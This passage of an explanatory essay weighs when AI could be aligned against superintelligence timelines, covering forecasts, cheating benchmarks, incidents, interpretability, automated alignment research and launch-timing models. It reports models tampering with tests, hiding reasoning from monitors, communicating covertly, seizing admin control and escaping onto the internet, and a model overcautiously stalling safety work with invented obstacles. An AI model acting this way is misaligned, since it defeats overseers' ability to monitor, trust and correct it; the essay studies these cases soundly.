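U could therefore plausibly fall anywhere from 2027 to well into the 2030s or later. thezvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

### When could someone align one?

The nearest thing to a public forecast of A is *Will the control problem be solved*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether this will happen before anyone creates a "weak" AGI. In late 2025, the median answer of 212 forecasters was 1% and the mean was 4.5%, so the more hopeful half must have averaged about 8% or more.

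The forecasters were more optimistic in April 2022, when they gave a 10% chance that the problem would be solved before AGI, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, a contest essay. *AI safety and timelines* explains that a solution could be alignment or another method of control, such as restricting what the AI can do. If researchers solve the problem after the first AGI but before the first superintelligence, the answer is still no.

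The 1% figure is therefore not the chance that A and U coincide. Another forecast on the site put the time from weak AGI to superintelligence at 28.7 months. On that forecast, if researchers solved alignment two years after weak AGI, they would miss the Metaculus question's deadline but still finish more than four months before superintelligence. The 1% figure does suggest that most of the forecasters expected the problem to remain open when fairly general AI arrived.

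In Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022), forecasters estimate the risk that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, depending on when AGI arrives. In late 2025 the figures were:

| AGI arrives in | Forecast risk |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

The table shows a risk 22 percentage points lower if AGI arrives in the 2030s than in the late 2020s, but that difference may not be the effect of delay alone. A world in which AGI arrives in 2050, for example, probably differs from ours in other ways. AGI may have turned out to need methods that are slower to develop and easier to control. Deliberately holding back today's methods until 2050 would not produce the same conditions. The forecasters may also believe that extra time helps, and many people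 would agree, but we can't separate the two explanations using these numbers.

Neither question measures progress in alignment. Forecasters on Metaculus can build a track record on elections or product launches, but not on creating superintelligence or solving the control problem, because no one has done either. They also read the same news and can see one another's forecasts, so 212 forecasters don't provide 212 independent pieces of evidence. Metaculus also can't reward a correct prediction of extinction, because no forecaster would be alive to receive the points.

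### Are newer models better behaved?

Researchers can measure some kinds of misbehaviour directly. One of the easiest to count is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, a model that can't write a working program may tamper with the tests so they pass.

In December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports far higher rates for other current models, with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's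 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The best of these rates are low compared with those of slightly older models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for MIRI, collects the earlier results. In February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. In June the coding company Cursor used an AI auditor to check 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, and the auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known answer in 63% of its successful solutions. Days later METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same set of software tasks. Because the tests differ, the fall from 80% to 4.1% doesn't measure how much models have improved, but it would be surprising if they hadn't improved at all.

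A second set of tests, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is a reason for caution. It records shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest chance of cheating at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok's was 78%. Claude's rate was nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model.

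Developers have also found remedies that work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) made test environments harder to exploit, which cut cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still did their tasks as well as before. Simple instructions may also help more than they used to. When METR told a model "Please do not cheat" in 2025, its cheating rate stayed at 80%, and the rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only the methods the designer intended. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can now sometimes manage the problem, because developers have made models extremely likely to follow instructions.

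The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, which would suggest that alignment is falling behind. Rogero cites two groups that found they do, each with one developer's models as an exception, and a third that found they cheat less.

But a falling rate may not be enough to keep pace. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a 0.8% rate would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and one with a 4.1% rate would have a 98% chance. Longer projects give agents more opportunities. If an agent has eight times as many per project, its rate must fall to one-eighth of its previous level for it to cheat as often per project as before.

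### What have agents done outside the tests?

Averages also hide how severe the worst failures are. One example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit security flaws. Rogero describes what led up to it. For more than two months, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system, at first to pass one another messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI then removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet.

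*Your AIs don't do what you want* notes that, for the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. We therefore can't infer from the attack how often a released model would do such a thing. The attack is better evidence about oversight, because OpenAI had a clear warning, fixed the particular flaws and still failed to prevent a worse incident within weeks.

Anthropic also had incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The company wrote to Congress that these were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the company later walked the letter back. A badly configured test can explain how Claude reached real systems, and perhaps why it mistook them for part of the exercise. But developers will make configuration mistakes with more capable models too.

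METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects many smaller cases. In 25 of them, agents both overstepped their authority and deceived someone, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every case. METR also thinks agents are far from able to keep an unauthorised operation running against a determined effort to shut it down. These findings are encouraging for now, provided that developers check the logs.

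Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often. It used an automated monitor to read models' reasoning and actions during tests and flag anything outside the rules. Every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's research also suggests that models are becoming harder to oversee.

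### Can researchers look inside the models?

A deceptive model can pass behavioural tests, so interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network. They originally aimed to break a network into parts people could understand and explain how those parts produce its behaviour.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers hoped to find single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as cats, but there were none. In 2023 they found that combinations of neurons seemed to stand for concepts, and they used smaller AIs to map the combinations in a very simple network. Maps of real language models were much less reliable. Different teams got different maps of the same AI, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. Lie detectors based on the maps generally did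 no better than simpler methods.

Two leading interpretability teams have since changed their priorities. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular problems and testing whether the solutions work. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) described in *Interpretability team priorities update* a similar shift in December 2026 towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

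One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may soon learn less from a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can also make a model's notes less informative. Rogero cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model when its notes revealed cheating, and the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions.

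The shift is partly good news. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are now useful enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Better monitors bring A closer for people who would accept a safety case. They do less to meet Soares and Fallenstein's stricter standard, which a full account of the network might have met. That account now looks further away, and two of the best-placed teams are putting less effort into it.

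### How much effort goes into safety?

Safety testers are short of time and money. In July 2026, some said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Tests of security skills were also becoming too expensive to build, because larger tests need more computing power.

Urgent problems also draw researchers away from long-term ones. Lindsey's team has recently spent much of its effort investigating incidents. Mazeika told IT Brew that the incidents made it seem more important to get practical measurements quickly, and perhaps to defer longer-term scientific understanding. This is a sensible response to models that are attacking real companies, but it may delay aligned superintelligence if alignment depends on the understanding that researchers are putting off.

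The balance between safety and capability work is hard to express as a ratio, because work that makes a model follow instructions could count as either. Published papers are also a poor substitute for spending. The Metaculus essay counted 560 papers on AI safety in the year to January 2022, but warned that some safety research stays private and that papers are not the same as progress. Even with an exact ratio, we wouldn't know whether alignment was keeping pace, because we don't know how much work alignment needs.

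### Does good behaviour today predict good behaviour later?

A low cheating rate is decent evidence about how the same model will behave on similar work. It is much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because even today's models often behave well in some situations but not in others.

Sehwag and Siegel (2025), in *Crumbling Under Pressure*, describe an experiment in which agents had to choose between a safe approach that kept failing and a harmful shortcut that worked. On average, the models chose the harmful option 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under pressure. OpenAI's o3 looked safest at first, with a rate of 2.2%, but this rose to 10.5% under the greatest pressure. It reached 40.3% when the researchers also gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, even though they had told the model what the tool would do. Much of o3's good behaviour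 therefore seems to have depended on the tool having an alarming name.

These were 2025 models, but newer work found a similar pattern. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. People would want a superintelligence largely for problems that nobody has solved yet.

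Bad behaviour can also spread from one area to others. Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Ordinary training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better, apparently because cheating no longer taught it to disobey. Rogero notes that this method has gaps and that researchers don't fully understand it. Still, if bad behaviour spreads this way, removing it early might improve behaviour well beyond what the tests cover, which is one reason to take Gray Swan's low rates seriously.

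The rates would mean less if models behaved well because they recognised the tests. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answers online. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. The cheating made the problem visible, but a model that recognised a test of honesty and used that knowledge to pass would leave no such sign.

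Running more tests would help only up to a point. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without any misbehaviour. None of those trials could safely give an AI a real chance to take control.

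## Can AI systems do the alignment work in time?

Human researchers may be too few and too slow to align a superintelligence in time, so developers hope to give much of the work to AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also do alignment research. I. J. Good had a similar hope in 1966, when he imagined an ultraintelligent machine telling people how to control it. Developers now plan to get help earlier, from AIs still too weak to take over.

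### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith calls this strategy "AI for AI safety" and explains it with two feedback loops. In the capability loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which helps them build the next version faster. In the safety loop, they use AI that is safe at its current level to improve safety. This lets them safely use more capable AI to improve safety further. If the capability loop runs much faster than the safety loop, developers will soon have systems more powerful than anyone can make safe.

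AI could help with each of Carlsmith's three factors:

- **Safety progress.** AIs could propose alignment methods, run the experiments and criticise the results. They could also make it harder for a rogue AI to do damage, for example by finding flaws in software or developing quick tests for new diseases.
- **Risk evaluation.** AIs could build safety tests and forecast what the next model will be able to do.
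- **Capability restraint.** AIs could help rivals negotiate, or design ways for them to check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

Carlsmith thinks alignment research is the most important of these uses. Critics such as Leahy and colleagues reply that people need aligned AI before they can rely on AI to help with alignment. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders thought that even human researchers were not up to the job, and that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. That would probably require a long worldwide halt. Carlsmith doubts that the world could manage one, and thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help before making a serious effort to use it.

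### What a tenfold speed-up would change

Suppose that, at today's pace, developers are five years from being able to build an unaligned superintelligence and eight years from being able to build an aligned one. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if AI speeds up the research by different amounts.

| Case | Capability research | Alignment research | U | A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
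| No help from AI | Today's pace | Today's pace | 5 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Equal help | 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 6 months | 9.6 months | 3.6 months |
| More help for capability | 10 times faster | 4 times faster | 6 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| More help for alignment | 10 times faster | 16 times faster | 6 months | 6 months | None |

With equal help, the gap shrinks from three years to less than four months, but alignment still comes second. A company relying on its lead gains nothing from the shorter gap if AI speeds up its rivals just as much, because a six-month lead would shrink to 18 days, still one-sixth of the gap. Governments might find it easier to maintain a treaty for four months than for three years, but they would have only six months to agree on it.

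If capability research became 10 times faster, alignment research would have to become 16 times faster to close the gap in this example. Developers could instead limit capability research to 6.25 times its original speed, so that both finished after 9.6 months.

Some alignment work may not speed up at all. If two of the eight years consist of slow experiments or decisions that people have to make, and the rest goes ten times faster, alignment still takes about two years and seven months. The gap is then just over two years. Capability research also has slow steps, such as long training runs, so the outcome depends on which kind of research has more of them.

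### The sweet spot

An AI that can't take over doesn't have to be fully aligned to be useful. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capabilities in which AIs can radically improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

Because the definition includes those precautions, people can widen the sweet spot. With better computer security and closer monitoring, an AI would have to be more capable before it could take over. The sweet spot would be narrow if AIs became very useful for safety only shortly before they became dangerous, and there would be none if they became dangerous first. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone can rule this out. The sweet spot may also differ between tasks, since an AI might be able to help with a treaty before it could do alignment research.

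The sweet spot is also shorter when AI improves faster. If it would last two years at one rate of progress, it would last one year at twice that rate and about ten weeks at ten times that rate.

Carlsmith suggests that if people can manage only limited restraint, it may be best to use it during the sweet spot. In a six-month pause before then, researchers would work at roughly their old pace. If AI has made alignment research ten times faster by the sweet spot, a pause of the same length would give them the equivalent of five years. If they wait until after it, they will be working with AIs that could take over.

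There are also good reasons not to save all restraint for this moment. People may not know when they have entered the sweet spot, and earlier pauses could give companies and governments practice that makes later ones easier. Carlsmith accepts that people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race ahead and stop at the last second. AIs in the sweet spot would also be very good at capability research, so developers would have the most to gain from continuing when they were supposed to stop.

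If developers continue past the sweet spot, they enter what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. AIs can still help with safety there, but only if alignment has already advanced far enough for people to trust them.

### Would the AIs do the work?

Carlsmith lists three basic objections to using AIs for alignment work. AIs capable enough to help may also be capable of taking over, power-seeking AIs may sabotage safety work, and people may be unable to tell whether the work is good.

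The takeover objection is that AIs may not be able to do useful alignment research before they can take over. Carlsmith replies that developers need only reach an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone able to do that could also build the lesser system, and it is probably much easier. People could also keep supervising the AI's work. Carlsmith adds that an AI that escaped human control would probably have to solve alignment for itself eventually. He therefore expects that, for at least some time before any takeover, somebody will have AIs able to do alignment research. He may be right, but that time could still be too short, or the AIs might not do the work honestly.

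An AI that wanted power would have a reason to do safety research badly and capability research well. It could plant errors or sandbag, which means deliberately holding back good ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways around this problem. AIs capable of this research may not scheme, researchers may detect and prevent scheming, or they may get good research even from an AI that is scheming. He finds the last option quite scary because it would probably require very good ways of judging the research.

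OpenAI has already found a model that does worse work on safety, though apparently not because of power-seeking. In August 2026, some of its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks that had the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

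The simplest explanation is that GPT-6 Astra was too cautious. When OpenAI excluded every case in which the model's reasoning showed even brief ethical doubts, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75. Thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that the model hadn't written down. In most of the sessions that first worried researchers, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

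A model with no plan can therefore give capability research an advantage. The case also lends some support to John Wentworth's criticism, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, that the list of objections described how people talk about AI better than what future AIs would do. Astra's behaviour falls somewhere between sabotage and an honest failure, and neither Carlsmith's objections nor his replies describe it very well.

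### Wrong answers that look right

Even an AI that does its best may make research mistakes that nobody notices. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental work, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, where people can't rely on experiments or proofs and have to judge an argument by thinking about it. What an honesty test measures, for instance, is partly a conceptual question. He proposes automating experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, AIs could run thousands of experiments to test whether a model that is honest on tasks people can check is also honest on tasks they can't.

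Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, explain how such a plan could fail without any scheming. They imagine a series of AI agents. The first agent and its human colleagues study the second and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the second agent, which helps to assess the third, and so on up to superintelligence. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would be right only about 60% of the time.

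An assessment can be wrong even if every experiment behind it is right. Suppose a developer uses three tests, each of which misses a scheming AI 10% of the time. If the developer assumes that the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. But if the tests share a blind spot and always fail together, the actual chance is one in ten, a hundred times higher.

Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. AIs also make errors that people don't expect, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. If developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. And an alignment method for superintelligence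 might depend on arguments that no human can follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, and physicists gave it up after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity counted against it. Being wrong for decades did little harm in that case, but alignment researchers may have to be right on the first critical try. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the same problem as a trade-off, since the most direct tests are often the least safe.

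Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. Developers could train AIs on research that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to research they can't, or they could break hard questions into parts that are easier to check. Neither approach yet deals well with shared blind spots. Their argument shows how a convincing safety assessment could be badly wrong, but not how often this would happen.

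### Alignment research that AI has already done

AIs are already good at some alignment research, particularly when a clear score shows whether an idea worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on how a weak model can teach a stronger one, a stand-in for humans supervising an AI more intelligent than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could.

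Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The copies' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which they had worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.

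*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Claude's methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between a model's original score and the best possible score. They also improved scores on tests that Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

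For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored Claude, which could test an idea, see the score and try again, typically more than 150 times per problem, while the humans couldn't revise theirs. Still, Claude cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so a developer could afford far more attempts by Claude.

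Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could align a stronger one, which is closer to what Carlsmith's safety loop needs. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but Sonnet was training the model to do well on the same kind of audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten problems and warn that the result doesn't apply directly to alignment as a whole.

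The researchers caught Claude cheating in 39 of its 1,601 attempts in the main experiments, or 2.4%. Mostly it resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, but sometimes it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. They point out that Claude wasn't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an AI trying harder to get a high score might tamper with the scoring.

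In all of this work, the AI had a score to improve. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AIs to become good at running alignment experiments soon, because capability research uses much the same skills. Choosing what to measure is harder to automate. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if AIs could do this conceptual work well, the alignment problem would be more or less solved, because they could then prepare and check the rest of the alignment work.

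### Which loop is faster?

AI is speeding up capability research at some companies, though less than the most striking figures suggest. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. In the second quarter of the year, contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. But code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that eight times as much code implies at least a little over twice as much research, if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

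METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, drawing on the company's index of test scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Employees had guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the speedup. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

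In October 2026, however, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Companies may differ in how well they use AI, but they also measure progress differently, so we can't tell how much of the difference between them is real. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that even at Anthropic, people remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw signs that AIs would soon contribute more on their own. It also saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

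No comparable figure exists for alignment. OpenAI reports that its staff spent 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Its November update also reports that agents succeeded in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. More staff time and better agents should help alignment research, but these figures don't measure how much closer anyone is to aligning a superintelligence.

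The evidence so far suggests that the capability loop has the advantage. It has already sped up progress at one leading company, while the best alignment results come from problems chosen because they were easy to score. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their experiments took half an hour each, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and a single two-day test takes as long as 96 half-hour ones.

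frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that companies improve AI at tasks they can measure, and that capability research has benchmarks but safety research has no large, general one. Such a benchmark would give companies something to compete on and could reveal models that, like Astra, do worse when the subject is safety. It would help less with conceptual work, where the hard part is deciding what to score.

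Developers also decide what their AIs work on. A company can move thousands of copies of a model from one kind of research to another almost at once, while it can't quickly turn its chip designers into alignment researchers. Carlsmith warns that a developer could have AIs as good as the best human alignment researchers and still fail because it gave them too little time or computing power.

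## How long is it worth waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that an aligned superintelligence might cure, and people will keep dying while developers wait for alignment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime.

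The best time to launch superintelligence depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting standard counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal standard also counts people who might live in the future, which makes extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom uses the person-affecting standard without claiming it is right, and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" more or less interchangeably.

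### Launching now or never

Suppose that people must either launch a superintelligence today or give it up for good. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

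(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

Here m0 is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve their quality, the limit falls to 33%.

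These limits are for an average, so they can be high even if few people benefit. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the limit would still be 77%. It would fall to 25% if only one in a hundred got them.

A reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* proposed a different deal, in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this deal horrible, even though it gives the same life expectancy as a 97% risk of universal death and is better in one respect, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. He added that people may have reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match.

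### When to stop waiting

Launching a superintelligence later is usually an option. If alignment research makes a launch safer each year, the question is when the safety gained from another year no longer outweighs what is lost by waiting.

A simplified model makes the trade-off clear. Let P0 be the probability that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and suppose that this risk falls at a constant rate *k*:

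P(t) = P0·exp(−kt).

Let *m* be the background hazard, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. Suppose also that nothing matters except living to see a good launch. The chance of that, for a launch after *t* years, is

exp(−mt) × (1 − P(t)).

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer at a rate of *k*P, but it also uses up some of the chance of being there, at a rate of *m*(1 − P). The best moment comes when the two are equal, which is when

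P = m/(m + k).

If P0 = 50% and *k* = 0.25, the risk falls by about 22% a year. With *m* = 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for one person's yearly risk of death, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 9%, after about 7 years. With *m* = 0.1%, Carlsmith's rough figure for an existential catastrophe not caused by AI, it is best to wait until the risk is 0.4%, after about 19 years.

| Launch | Chance that a person alive today sees a good launch | Chance that civilisation does |
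|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| After 7 years | 77% | 91% |
| After 19 years | 62% | 98% |

People who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore disagree by more than a decade about when to launch it. If the launch is delayed from year 7 to year 19, the average person loses 15 percentage points and civilisation gains 7.

The starting risk P0 doesn't appear in the formula m/(m + k), so a higher P0 makes the wait longer but doesn't change the level of risk at the end of it. In this example, doubling P0 adds a little under three years.

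Binder worked out this rule for humanity as a whole in a 2021 model that Bostrom cites. If the risk of launching falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk falls to about 1%. It should not wait forever, because a constant background risk, however small, would eventually destroy it. A government that worries more about its own survival would launch sooner. If it saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would launch at a risk of about 9%, about 21 years earlier than humanity should.

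Bostrom's own model counts years of life instead of the chance of a good launch. Writing *r* for the rate at which the risk falls, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) · ln[P0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or zero if that is negative. For the example above it gives 6.9 years, so the simpler rule loses very little. The table below has a selection of his results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
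|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects the 14.3 given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A reader who recalculated the table in the discussion of the paper found the mistake, and the paper's formula gives 31.4.

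Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls quickly, waiting longer soon does little to reduce it further. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it so slowly that the average person does better to launch at any risk below about 69%.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people care 3% less about each year further into the future, centuries of extra life count for less, and the waits get longer. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, and allowing for this caution raises the wait to 8.4 years, when the risk at launch is still 20.6%. Many of the waits are short partly because someone who counts only existing people and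 expects them to gain so much will accept a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

All of these models treat superintelligence as a step risk, faced once. The economist Charles Jones instead imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year it runs. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, explains that people must then decide how long to leave it on. In Jones's model, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If the AI also reduces death rates, people should accept much more risk, for the same reason as in Bostrom's model.

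### How high is the background hazard?

Carlsmith thinks an annual death risk of 2.5% is too high for an individual, and death statistics support him. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. At 2.5%, 200 million would die. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people have 40 years left on average and a constant risk of death. But most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their risk comes late in life, so a constant 2.5% overstates the risk over the next few years about threefold. Using 0.75% in the simplified model raises the best wait from 7 years to 11. The higher figure is more reasonable for a wait of several decades, because today's population would be much older by the end of it.

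To estimate the risk to civilisation while it waits, Carlsmith starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 6% chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI over the next century, and rounds it up to 10%, or 0.1% a year. He concludes that delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces misalignment risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether the aim is to protect civilisation or the individuals alive now. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

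The risk from other dangers could change during the wait. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, each year of waiting will add more risk. But an aligned superintelligence might not remove the other dangers straight away, in which case waiting would add less risk than the models assume.

Carlsmith's reasoning also counts against waiting for a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement among experts, as some supporters of a long halt want to do. If a launch carried a 0.2% risk and research was lowering that risk by a tenth each year, another year of waiting would remove 0.02 percentage points of risk but add 0.1 points from other dangers, so waiting for certainty would be more dangerous than launching.

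### What about future generations?

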